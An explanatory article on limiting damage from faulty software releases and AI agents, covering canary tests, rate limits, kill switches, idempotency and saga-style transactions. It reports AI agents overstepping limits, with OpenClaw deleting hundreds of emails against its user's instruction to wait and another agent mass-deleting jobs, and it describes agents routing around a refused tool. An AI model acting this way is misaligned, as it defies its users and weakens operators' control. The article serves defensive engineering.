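Netflix's developers were using Kayenta to test the same canary repeatedly as data came in. To measure how this affects false alarms, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 canaries that were identical to their controls. They tested after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. Testing each run only once should have raised about five false alarms in total. With repeated testing, the Mann-Whitney test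 raised 57 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised 64.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. Lindon and colleagues draw a band around the measured distribution of, say, response times in each group, and raise an alarm when the canary's band and the control's stop overlapping. For a single look after n measurements, the band extends this far on either side, where α is the accepted chance of error:

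**√(ln(2/α) / 2n)**

For a band that holds at every look, however many there are, they use:

**0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)**

With 1,000 measurements and α at 5%, the first formula gives 4.3 percentage points and the second gives 8.7. The sequential band is twice as wide, so it needs about four times as much data to be equally precise at any given moment. In return, the operator can check the results after every measurement and stop as soon as the bands separate. In the simulation, this test raised no false alarms.

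The operator also needs a way to end the test when nothing is wrong. A developer can set the smallest difference that matters, and the test passes once the bands rule out any larger difference.

Because the bands cover the whole distribution, they can reveal faults that don't show up in an average. For example, a new version might make playback start slightly sooner for most viewers but much later for a few with slow connections. Netflix's engineers would consider this a serious fault, but the average might not change.

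In one real release, the sequential test detected slower playback after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on several kinds of device. Lindon and colleagues say the older method would have needed 30 minutes or more. They chose these two examples from a service with very high traffic, and a small company would wait much longer to collect the same number of measurements.

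A simpler sequential test counts errors. If the canary and the control get equal traffic and are equally reliable, the next error is as likely to come from one as from the other, like a coin toss. This holds even if traffic triples in the evening, because it triples for both. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) describes a test that, after each error, updates the odds that the coin is biased. Raising an alarm when the odds reach 20 to 1 keeps the chance of ever raising a false one at 5% or less. In the simplest version, if the first n errors all come from the canary, the odds are 2^n/(n + 1), which passes 20 at the eighth error. An operator who looked only once, and tested only for a worse canary, would need five in a row.

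The measurements have to be independent. If one customer with a broken browser retries eight times, the eight errors should count as only one. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that repeated measurements of the same person can raise the false alarm rate even in a standard sequential test. Which test suits a company depends partly on its data. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* recommends considering whether measurements arrive continuously or in batches, and whether the company can estimate how many it will eventually have.

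### How many incidents canaries prevent

The published figures are encouraging, but they come from companies describing their own systems. Soon after Kayenta's release, the navigation company Waze estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovich and Chamley report this estimate but don't explain how Waze made it. Google, which helped develop Kayenta, also owns Waze.

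CloudKitchens reports that before it had canaries, bad releases caused well over 75% of its outages, and finding and reversing one could take more than an hour. In the third quarter of 2025, its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases. That was 82% more than in the previous quarter, while canary releases rose by 28%, so the number blocked per canary release rose by about 42%. In the months before, the company had added Fisher's test, finer control over how much traffic a canary receives, and checks that follow orders from start to finish.

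Those improvements probably explain much of the rise, but more of the releases may also have been bad. The count also depends on labels, which staff assigned by hand for some randomly chosen releases and a language model assigned for the rest. Dauginis and Chen write only that many of the 1,100 blocked releases could have harmed users, so the count doesn't measure how many outages were prevented.

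A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. Google's engineers considered letting a random share of failed canaries through to see what happened, but decided that too many other things affect how bad an outage becomes.

### Faults that the comparison does not show

A canary can easily miss rare, severe harm. Suppose the mail-order company's agent sends one customer's medical papers to a neighbour for every 10,000 addresses it changes. A canary of 2,000 addresses has an 18% chance of including such a case, while the full run would produce about 20.

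A fault that affects only some customers is also harder to detect than the size of the canary suggests. If a random sample of 2,000 addresses includes 20 flats above shops, the sample size for a fault that affects only such flats is 20. Twenty successful deliveries are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% for those flats.

Other damage appears too slowly for a canary to catch. KL and colleagues mention faults that become visible only after hours of traffic, when other releases are already waiting. The delay is worse for the mail-order company, because a customer who orders once a year may not discover a wrong address for months, and the company can't tell from the address alone whether the agent was right until a parcel goes out.

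When the canary and the control share a database, a fault can make the canary look better than the control. At CloudKitchens, some canaries changed the format of shared data to one the old version could not read, and the control's error rate rose above the canary's. Meta now also runs the checks of other services that the changed one depends on. *FIRE* (2026) deals with a related problem in tests that replay requests to a new version, where the new version's calls mix with live traffic in shared systems. Its monitors separate detecting that a system is unhealthy from identifying the cause.

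The hardest faults to detect are actions that succeed but should never have happened. Dauginis and Chen give the example of a release that accidentally deletes part of a service. The canary then has no measurements for that part, and the software can't determine whether the removal was intentional.

AI agents often fail without causing an error. When the address agent deletes a flat number, the database carries out a valid command and returns a success code, as it does for a correct change. The call that deleted PocketOS's production database also worked as designed. A canary that compares only errors and response times would miss both failures.

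The company therefore has to measure results outside the agent's own system, such as returned parcels and complaints. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* extends sequential testing to such events, including customer support calls. But complaints come late, and some customers never complain.

People can also check a random sample of the agent's changes. If a clerk compares 300 changed addresses with the originals and finds no mistakes, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% for the error rate. If the clerk would notice only half of the mistakes, the limit is 2%. *ICAN-Deploy* leaves actions awaiting human review out of its calculation, because counting them as violations caused false alarms whenever the reviewer took a break. But leaving them out makes the agent look better than it is if they are the most doubtful actions.

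Even a 1% error rate would mean 1,980 wrong addresses among the remaining 198,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a clerk who never missed a mistake would have to check 3,000 changes, which at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours.

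## Limits on how fast and how much an agent may act

If a clerk takes 30 seconds to check each address, an agent making 50 changes a second will have finished the remaining 198,000 by the time the clerk has checked 132. Several kinds of limit can hold the agent back while the clerk works.

### The token bucket

Many rate limits use the token bucket algorithm. The bucket is a counter that holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Each action uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the limiter delays or refuses the next action.

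In any period of t minutes, the agent can use the tokens already in the bucket, of which there are at most b, and the r × t tokens that arrive during the period. So the number of actions is at most

**b + r × t**

Suppose the bucket holds five tokens and gains one a minute, and people need ten minutes to detect a fault. The agent can take at most 5 + 1 × 10 = 15 wrong actions in that time. Without the limit, an agent taking two actions a second could take 1,200.

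An operator can also start from the damage it would accept. If the mail-order company can tolerate 100 wrong addresses and needs 11 minutes to detect a fault and stop the agent, b + 11r must not exceed 100. A burst (b) of 12 and a rate (r) of eight a minute would meet this limit. The agent would need more than 17 days to go through all 200,000 addresses.

A simpler limiter counts actions and resets the count to zero at the start of each clock minute. With a limit of 100 a minute, an agent can take 100 actions in the last second of one minute and 100 more in the first second of the next. A token bucket with the same average rate and a burst of five would allow at most eight actions in those two seconds.

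If the limiter queues excess actions, they may still run after someone has stopped the agent. Refusing them avoids this, but the agent may then retry them repeatedly.

The operator also has to decide what counts as one action. If the limiter counts calls, a single database command that changes 200,000 addresses uses one token, as would the call that deleted PocketOS's database. The limiter could instead use one token per record, or refuse any command that affects more than 50 records. Either way, it needs a count of the affected records before the command runs. A command to delete the whole database needs a delay or a second person's approval instead.

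### Limits on totals, spending and capacity

A rate limit slows the damage from a faulty agent but does not stop it. If an agent limited to ten changes a minute starts making wrong changes at six on Friday evening, it can make 37,800 of them by nine on Monday morning. A total budget of 2,000 changes would stop it on Friday night, even if nobody was watching.

Operators combine several kinds of limit, because each bounds something different:

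| Limit | Example for the mail-order company | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | A burst of 20 changes, then 10 a minute | Damage in a given time |
| Total budget | 2,000 changes, until a person renews the budget | Damage from a fault that nobody notices |
| Concurrency cap | Four changes in progress at once | Work left unfinished if the agent stops |
| Spending cap | £50 a day on a paid address-checking service | Money lost |
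| Capacity floor | At least eight of ten servers stay in service | How far all agents together can weaken the system |
| Circuit breaker | A halt if more than 5% of the last 200 changes return errors | How long a visible fault continues |

A concurrency cap also limits speed. If each change takes two seconds and four can run at once, the agent can make at most two changes a second. If the database becomes overloaded and each change takes 20 seconds, the rate falls to one every five seconds without anyone stepping in.

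A spending cap has to count costs as the agent incurs them. A cap based on Amazon's billing data would take effect a day late.

A circuit breaker works only if the fault produces a signal. For example, a breaker that counts errors would never trip on the deleted flat numbers. Rate limits and budgets still apply when no person or program has detected a fault.

### Knight Capital's disconnected limits

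On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in software that sent orders to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the fault and the limits that failed to contain it.

Knight had installed new code on its eight servers in stages over several days, but a technician missed one server. The new code reused a setting that had once turned on an old trading function. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the missed server ran the old function.

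That function split each customer's order into smaller ones and had originally stopped once it had traded enough shares, which in effect gave each order a total budget. In 2005, engineers had moved the code that counted the shares, and nobody had retested the function. It now kept sending orders without stopping.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

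The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million. At a steady pace, the trades would have passed it in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Instead, Knight relied on staff watching a monitoring program that did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where these trades came from because the account held trades from several sources.

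The software stayed connected to the market while engineers looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running the old function too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

A US rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, already required better controls. Adopted in 2010, it requires brokers to have systems designed to stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits from reaching the market. They must also be designed to block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders that exceed limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

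Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. It checked that the existing controls worked but did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The SEC also noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the software with those entering it. A limit on the ratio of outgoing to incoming orders could have caught the fault within seconds, even if each order looked ordinary by itself.

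### Amazon's minimum capacity

On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer following an established procedure tried to remove a few servers from a system that the S3 storage service uses for billing. The engineer typed one value incorrectly, and the command removed many more servers than intended. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, two other systems, which S3 needed to find and store files, lost so much capacity that AWS had to restart both completely. AWS had not restarted either in its larger regions for years. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal.

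AWS changed the removal tool to remove servers more slowly, which gives people time to notice a mistake. The tool also now refuses any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity. If a service needs 80 of its 100 servers, this floor limits the loss to 20, whether one command removes all 20 or 20 agents remove one each.

AWS expected the changes to prevent another mistyped command from causing a similar event. That is plausible for this tool, but a floor protects only the systems it covers, and AWS had many other tools to check.

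According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an automatic safeguard elsewhere in AWS removed too much capacity during a larger outage in Virginia in October 2025. AWS's load balancers, which spread customers' traffic over many machines, use a separate program to check which machines are healthy. New machines were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so some kept failing and then passing the checks even though they were healthy. These repeated changes overloaded the checking program, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took working machines out of service.

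Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. and turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. AWS is adding a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove through failover. A circuit breaker needs similar care because it can also take healthy parts of a system out of use if its measurements are wrong.

### Limits for AI agents

Google requires agent-specific rate limits and automatic circuit breakers for AI agents that work on its live systems, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. People must also be able to interrupt any action easily. To take a group of machines out of service, an agent must send a request to a separate control system instead of running the command itself. The control system checks that enough capacity will remain and applies a global rate limit. It treats requests from people and agents the same way, so it would also check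 a mistyped command like the one at AWS.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, publishes the values it uses. Its Agentic Workflows run AI agents in response to events such as a new bug report. The agents can only read the project. They pass any changes to a separate system, which checks them and enforces limits. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* lists these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
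| Tasks that one run can assign to other agents | 1 by default |
| Other workflows that one run can start | 1 by default |
| Wait between assignments to agents | 10 seconds, fixed |
| Wait between starting workflows | 5 seconds, fixed |
| Agent jobs running at once | 1 for each AI engine |
| Longest time an agent can run | 20 minutes by default |

The caps of one prevent exponential growth. If every agent could start three more, the tenth generation would contain 3^10 = 59,049 agents instead of one. A chain of single agents could still continue indefinitely, so GitHub also doesn't start new workflows when its workflows' automated account posts a comment or opens an issue. Project owners can also set a deadline, such as 48 hours after the start.

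The fixed waits provide little protection by themselves. If an owner raises the cap and a run assigns tasks to five agents, the waits add only 40 seconds. GitHub also offers an optional limit on how often each user can start a workflow, but by default it exempts everyone who can change the project. An agent using a developer's account would therefore be exempt.

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes why engineers at Anthropic began limiting deletions. An agent was clearing up computing jobs it had classed as no longer useful. One step in its selection returned nothing, which left the command without a filter, so it matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training runs that may not have had saved copies. The agent was using its operator's credentials, so it had permission for every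 deletion.

A neighbouring team then built an hourly cap on deletions that applies separately to each resource type and each namespace (a division of the computing cluster). People can override the cap in exceptional cases, but the override does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions, but that depends on what the limit counts. If the jobs had been spread evenly over 20 namespaces, a cap of ten per namespace would have allowed all 200 deletions.

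Malhotra's team also considers how visible a mistake would be. Its agent may turn a skipped software test back on, because if that is a mistake, the test fails and engineers notice. Only a person may turn a test off, because doing so wrongly could let a bug through with no warning.

### Many agents and one limit

With n agents, each with its own token bucket, the bound becomes n × (b + r × t). Twenty agents with a burst of five and a rate of one a minute can together take 300 wrong actions in ten minutes, where one agent could take 15. Starting new agents makes this worse, because each begins with a full bucket.

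An agent could also get a full bucket by changing its name, if the limiter lets callers identify themselves. Anthropic prevents this by sending each agent's calls through a proxy, a program that adds an identity the agent cannot edit. Any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity, so they share the agent's allowance.

The mail-order company could give its database one bucket for all agents. Twenty agents together could then make only 15 changes in the ten minutes, but one runaway agent could use up every token and leave the others idle. A small bucket for each agent and a larger shared one would limit both the total number of changes and the share any one agent could take.

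The company also needs to watch the combined effect of actions that are each within the limits. One of Anthropic's agents opens an investigation whenever an automated test job fails. One morning it opened far more investigations than normal, and an alarm alerted an engineer. Each investigation looked reasonable, but dozens of the failures had a single cause. The team told the agent to look for shared causes first, and it opened fewer duplicates the next time.

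### Limits designed for people

Existing rate limits often fit agents badly. *The Rate Limit You Set for Humans an Agent Saturates* (Pan) describes a service that allows 100 calls a minute. Its busiest customer made about 20, so the limit seemed generous. An agent that makes a call every 30 milliseconds reaches the limit in three seconds.

If the agent continues at the permitted rate all day, it makes 144,000 calls. The service may never have been tested at that level, because human users stop to read, think and sleep. But the agent may be doing what the customer pays for, such as updating 1,000 records in one burst and then doing nothing until the next day. Lowering the limit would block this work, while raising it for everyone would let a faulty agent make more calls.

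Pan suggests separating the amount of work a customer has bought from the threshold for cutting off a caller that behaves abnormally, for example by repeating failed calls. People and agents on the same account would have separate buckets, so a runaway agent could not lock out its owner. Agents with large jobs could reserve capacity in advance. Pan's example is illustrative and does not come from measurements, but its arithmetic applies to any limit that assumes callers will pause.

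### How retries add to the load

Software often retries requests that fail or that a limiter refuses, so retries add the most work when a system is least able to handle it. If a request passes through three programs and each makes up to three attempts, the system behind them can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests instead of one.

During the October 2025 outage, a program at AWS had to re-establish contact with so many physical servers that attempts timed out before it could complete them. It queued new attempts, which added to the backlog until it could make no progress. Engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the program's machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 AM, the program had re-established contact with every server.

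Many customers who tried to start new virtual machines still received errors because AWS was restricting requests. AWS did not begin to relax the restrictions until 11:23. It plans to improve another part of the system by tightening the limit on incoming work as the queue grows.

An AI agent may also respond to a refusal by trying a different tool. If the mail-order company limits only its address-editing tool, the agent might change the same records with a direct database command. A limit in the database would cover both methods.

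### Stopping an agent that is already running

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she agreed. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it to end its processes.

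Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the agent's context, the text a language model can take into account at one time. The agent compressed the earlier part of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) also traces the failure to the difference in size. The small inbox was in effect a canary test, but it could not reveal this fault because it never filled the agent's context.

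The instruction to wait was also Yue's main limit, and it existed only as text that the agent could lose. Malhotra says that one such written instruction at Anthropic works about 80% of the time. If the email service had refused more than ten deletions an hour, that limit would have held even after the agent lost the instruction. Yue could then have taken several minutes to reach her computer and lost at most a few more emails.

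OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes the company's central system, which can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job has an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, the software rejects the request.

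The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software stores recent answers for a short time, which lets the system handle a very large number of requests. Raj reports that OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, every job it covers loses access to its models. This interrupts useful research, but it also prevents an agent from escaping the stop mechanism by breaking it.

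An agent working at the pace of Anthropic's clean-up agent could delete another 78 jobs in 35 seconds, and Knight's software made an average of about 52,000 trades in that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order to stop, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. If noticing and deciding take ten minutes, reducing the 35 seconds to zero shortens the total by about 5%.

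Control Room stops the model but may not stop the program around it. If an agent has already started a script that deletes 50 records a second, the script may keep running without further output from the model. An operator therefore also needs a way to stop the script, such as withdrawing its access to the database.

### Work left half done

Stopping an agent can cause damage. Suppose the mail-order company's agent deletes a customer's old address and then writes the corrected one. If someone stops it between the two steps, the customer's record has no address. A database can prevent this by treating both steps as a single transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. It cannot do the same for a step in another company's system, such as an order to a courier.

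Blocking one step of an automated task can have the same effect as stopping the task. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's automation began replacing machines in some customers' Redshift databases, but the replacement machines could not start. This left the databases stuck in a "modifying" state, and customers could not use them. AWS did not finish restoring them until 4:05 the next morning, almost 14 hours after the main outage had ended.

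Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after it stopped the software, and it lost $460 million on them. Returning to the old code could not cancel the trades either.

When stopping an agent, it is usually safer to let it finish its current action and block the next one, unless that action is doing serious harm. This delays the stop until the action finishes. Stopping is easier when few actions are in progress, because an agent with 50 unfinished changes can leave 50 records in an uncertain state, compared with one record if it makes changes one at a time.

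## Making calls to outside systems one at a time

Making one change at a time also lets an agent see the result of each change before it makes the next, which may limit a mistake to a single customer.

### How an AI agent makes its calls

A language model cannot carry out an action by itself. It writes a tool call, which names a tool, such as "refund", and gives details, such as an order number and an amount. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a cycle in which a company's program sends the model a request and a list of tools, the model replies with a call, and the program runs it and sends back the result. The model then gives its final answer or makes another call.

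A model can write several calls in one reply. If the mail-order company asks it to refund 40 customers, it may write all 40 refund calls before seeing the result of any. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* explains that current Anthropic models write several calls by default when a request benefits from several tools. The mail-order company's program can then run the calls together or in order. Anthropic says running calls together is usually safe if they are independent and only read data, and suggests running them in order if they change something or depend on each other.

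Developers can also turn parallel calls off. Setting `disable_parallel_tool_use` to true in Anthropic's interface, or `parallel_tool_calls` to false in OpenAI's, limits the model to at most one call per reply in normal use. The model then receives each result before it writes the next call.

Running a batch of 40 calls in order gives less protection. The program can stop at the first failure and tell the model which calls it skipped, as Anthropic requires for tools that operate a computer or a browser. But a refund of the wrong amount doesn't count as a failure, so the program will make all 40 calls unless it checks the amounts itself.

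The settings also have gaps. If the refund tool accepts a list, the model can refund 40 customers with one call. Two agents can still make calls simultaneously, even if each is limited to one call at a time.

### Forty refunds

Suppose 40 customers have each returned one item from a larger order, and the agent mistakenly refunds the whole order every time. Each refund takes two seconds. The result of each refund shows the amount refunded, so comparing that amount with the price of the returned item reveals the mistake immediately.

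If the agent sends all 40 refunds at once, it finishes in two seconds and all 40 are wrong. Sending them one at a time would take 80 seconds, but the agent would stop after one wrong refund. It could also send batches of 1, 3, 9 and 27 and check the results after each. The four batches would take eight seconds, and the mistake would still affect only one customer.

The batches do less well against other faults:

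| Fault | Wrong refunds, all at once (2 seconds) | Wrong refunds, one at a time (80 seconds) | Wrong refunds, growing batches (8 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 are wrong, and it shows immediately | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Four are wrong, in random places, and it shows immediately | 4 | 1 | 1.8 on average |
| The last four are wrong, and it shows immediately | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All 40 are wrong, and it shows after 30 seconds | 40 | 16 | 40 |
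| All 40 are wrong, and it shows the next day | 40 | 40 | 40 |

These times assume that the job runs without faults and that checking takes no time. If the model needs three seconds to read each set of results, making the calls one at a time takes 200 seconds and making them in batches takes 20.

If only four of the 40 refunds are wrong, there is a 19% chance that all four are in the last batch, which the agent makes all at once. Thirteen correct refunds are weak evidence about the other 27, since they rule out only failure rates above about 21%. The agent can improve its chances of finding errors before the last batch by including different kinds of refund in the early batches, such as one to a card, one to a gift voucher and one in a foreign currency.

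When the mistake takes 30 seconds to show, waiting that long between refunds would bring the number of wrong ones back down to one, but the job would take about 21 minutes. With the same wait between batches instead, the job would take 98 seconds.

Increasing the batch size as the job proceeds saves even more time on larger jobs. Tripling it each time would cover all 200,000 addresses in 12 batches, although the last would contain more than half of them.

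### When a call gets no answer

Sometimes the connection drops before the result of a refund arrives. The request may never have reached the payment company, or the refund may have gone through and only the reply got lost. If the agent tries again, a customer who is owed £20 may get £40, but if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing.

*Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, warns that even an error message may leave the outcome unknown. After a general server error, a refund may or may not have happened. An agent that makes one call at a time has only one such refund to investigate, rather than the 40 it could have if it sent all 40 refund requests together.

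Trying again is harmless if the action is idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether the agent carries it out once or several times. Setting a customer's postcode to a particular value is idempotent, but refunding £20 is not. An idempotency key can make it so. With the method in Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a refund would work like this:

1. The company's program creates a unique key for the refund, saves it and sends it with the request.
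2. Stripe makes the refund and stores the result under that key.
3. If no reply arrives, the program sends the same request with the same key.
4. Stripe finds the key and returns the stored result without making a second refund. If the first request never arrived, Stripe makes the refund now.

If the second request has the same key but a different amount, Stripe returns an error. If the first request is still running, the program should wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second refund.

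The protection also expires. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and a later retry could pay the customer again. Stripe therefore advises developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and look up what happened. In version 2, the protection lasts 30 days.

With an AI agent, the program around the model should create the key. If the model generates a new key for each call, every retry counts as a new refund. If the program instead bases the key on the return number, a retry can't pay the customer twice within the window, even if the model has no record of its first attempt. OpenAI similarly advises having the program supply any order numbers it already knows. Basing the key on the order number would be a mistake, though, because if a customer returned two £20 items from one order on the same day, Stripe would treat the second refund as a repeat and not pay it.

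Restarts can also cause repeated actions. *Always-On Agents* describes agents that replay earlier steps after a restart, duplicating effects they can't reverse. Saving the key outside the agent's memory protects against this, but the key can't be used to check whether the refund was right.

### Sagas: giving each step a way back

A task with several steps can fail halfway. Within one database, a transaction keeps the task from being left half done, but a long transaction ties up resources and delays shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones so that other work could run in between. If the sequence fails partway, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps that were completed. Developers now use sagas for tasks that span several systems.

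Suppose the mail-order company's agent exchanges a faulty lamp for a more expensive one:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the new lamp | Release it |
| 2 | Charge the £15 difference | Refund £15 |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking |
| 4 | Email the delivery date to the customer | None |

If the courier booking fails, the agent refunds the £15 and then releases the lamp. In general, if step j fails, the compensating actions run from step j − 1 back to step 1. The order can vary, and Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* suggests starting with the system most sensitive to inconsistent data.

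The email comes last because the agent can't unsend it. If the agent sent it first and 5% of courier bookings then failed, 50 of every 1,000 customers would get a delivery date for a parcel that was not coming. Microsoft advises taking irreversible steps only after all critical checks have succeeded.

A saga can also have a point of no return in the middle, which Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the pivot. After the pivot, the system has to finish the saga, so it retries the remaining steps until they succeed, which means those steps must be idempotent. For example, if an email fails after the courier has collected the lamp, the agent should keep trying to send it rather than refund the £15.

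A compensating action may recover only part of the cost, as when an airline doesn't fully refund a cancelled flight. Other people can also see the effects of each step before the saga is complete, so a customer may find the lamp sold out while the agent is holding it for an exchange that later fails. The compensating action can itself fail, so Microsoft recommends making it idempotent, recording its progress and alerting a person if retries don't work.

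Undoing everything can also be the wrong response. If one courier has no vans free, the agent can try another. In Microsoft's example, a traveller whose hotel is full may prefer changing hotels to losing three flights, and Microsoft wants the traveller to make that decision.

### Transactions for AI agents

A developer writing an ordinary saga usually knows the steps in advance, but an AI agent chooses them as it works, so the software around the agent has to track what the agent has done and what can still be undone.

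*GoEX* (2024) proposed letting a model's action run before a person checks the result, with an undo function and limits on the damage. Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025), a system for groups of agents, instead pairs each operation with a compensating one. It also records which steps depend on which, so if a flight falls through, it can cancel the hotel and train bookings that went with it. Chang and Geng consider language models unreliable at finding their own errors, so separate agents, each given little context, check the work.

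Being able to undo actions may also make an agent more effective. In *STRATUS*, Chen et al. (2025) built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. If a repair fails, the agents can return the system to a safe state and try a different repair. On two sets of test problems, their success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. Independent evidence from live systems is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found that every report of such agents in production came from the operator that built them.

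Compensation can't help with an email that has already gone out. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, deal with this by holding irreversible actions back until the rest of the task has succeeded. A developer first labels each tool according to whether its effects are reversible. If an agent then books a trip, Atomix works as follows:

1. It makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately, because it can cancel them.
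2. It holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is in a queue.
3. When the agent has finished, Atomix accepts no more actions for that trip and waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to end.
4. If everything has succeeded, it sends the email. If something has failed, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which something went wrong, such as a failed tool or a timeout, and the email should not have gone out:

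| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Every properly configured method sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods that also hold actions back matched Atomix's zero but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

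The advantage was smaller in a test of recovery from faults. The researchers made 30% of an agent's calls fail in simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks with no leftover damage, restoring a saved state completed 16, and the other methods completed two at most. Restoring a saved state is simpler and worked about as well, provided that nothing irreversible was involved. The researchers set the failure rate high as a stress test, and they wrote their own versions of the competing methods.

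Atomix also kept agents from interfering with each other. When four agents tried to cancel or change the same orders, unprotected runs had about five conflicts each and runs with Atomix had none. A single lock that let only one agent work at a time also prevented conflicts, but the other agents had to wait even when they needed different orders.

The result for the wrongly labelled email tool is the most worrying, because Sufi's review found that draft labels for agents' tools are often too lenient. An agent can also bypass Atomix by reaching a system through a route that Atomix doesn't cover.

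Two irreversible actions in one task create a further problem, because only one can come last. If Atomix sends a bank transfer and then fails to send an email, the task remains half done. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software between the agent and the outside systems can solve this. The bank and the email service would both have to support a shared commit procedure.

Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense, though developers can add their own check before the final step. Newer designs make such checks part of the transaction. *Cordon* (2026) examines a task's waiting actions together, along with the agent's authority and the origin of the data it used, before releasing any of them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) lets a task take effect only if it meets conditions set for that task. For the 40 refunds, one condition could be that no refund exceeds the price of the returned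 item. That would stop the whole-order mistake before it cost anything, but only if someone had thought to set the condition beforehand.

Holding actions back also removes some of the benefit of working in sequence. If the agent queues 40 refunds, it gets 40 acknowledgements but no actual results to learn from. If the checks missed a mistake, releasing all the refunds at the end would repeat it 40 times. The company could instead release the queue in growing batches.

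### Starting likely next steps early

Working in sequence wastes time when the agent waits for one call to finish before preparing the next. If it takes one second to look up each order and two seconds to refund it, forty orders take 120 seconds. Looking up the next order while the current refund is running reduces the total to 81 seconds, and a mistake that shows immediately still affects only one customer.

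In that example the agent already knows which order comes next. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that have to guess. While a slow model or tool is working, a faster model predicts its answer and starts the call that would follow. If the prediction is right, the next result is already on its way. Otherwise, the agent discards the early call and continues as normal.

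In chess games between AI agents, the faster model made three guesses at each move. One of the three was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time on average over five runs. In simulated conversations with a shop's customers, models correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the calls the agent would need. Guessing took two or three seconds, while a customer typically needs about 30 seconds to type a message, so the agent could often have the information ready when the message arrived.

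The possible saving has a limit. If all calls take equally long, guessing takes no time and a guess is right with probability p, the share of time saved is

**p / (1 + p)**

Even perfect guesses cut the total time by at most half, because the agent looks one step ahead and can at best run two calls in the time of one. For the chess games, the formula gives a saving of about 35%. The actual saving was lower, partly because some correct guesses led to positions that needed little thought. Looking several steps ahead raises the limit but can waste more work when an early guess is wrong.

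Extra guesses also cost money. In the chess test, pursuing only guesses that seemed more than 50% likely to be right added the least cost and saved more time than always pursuing one or two guesses.

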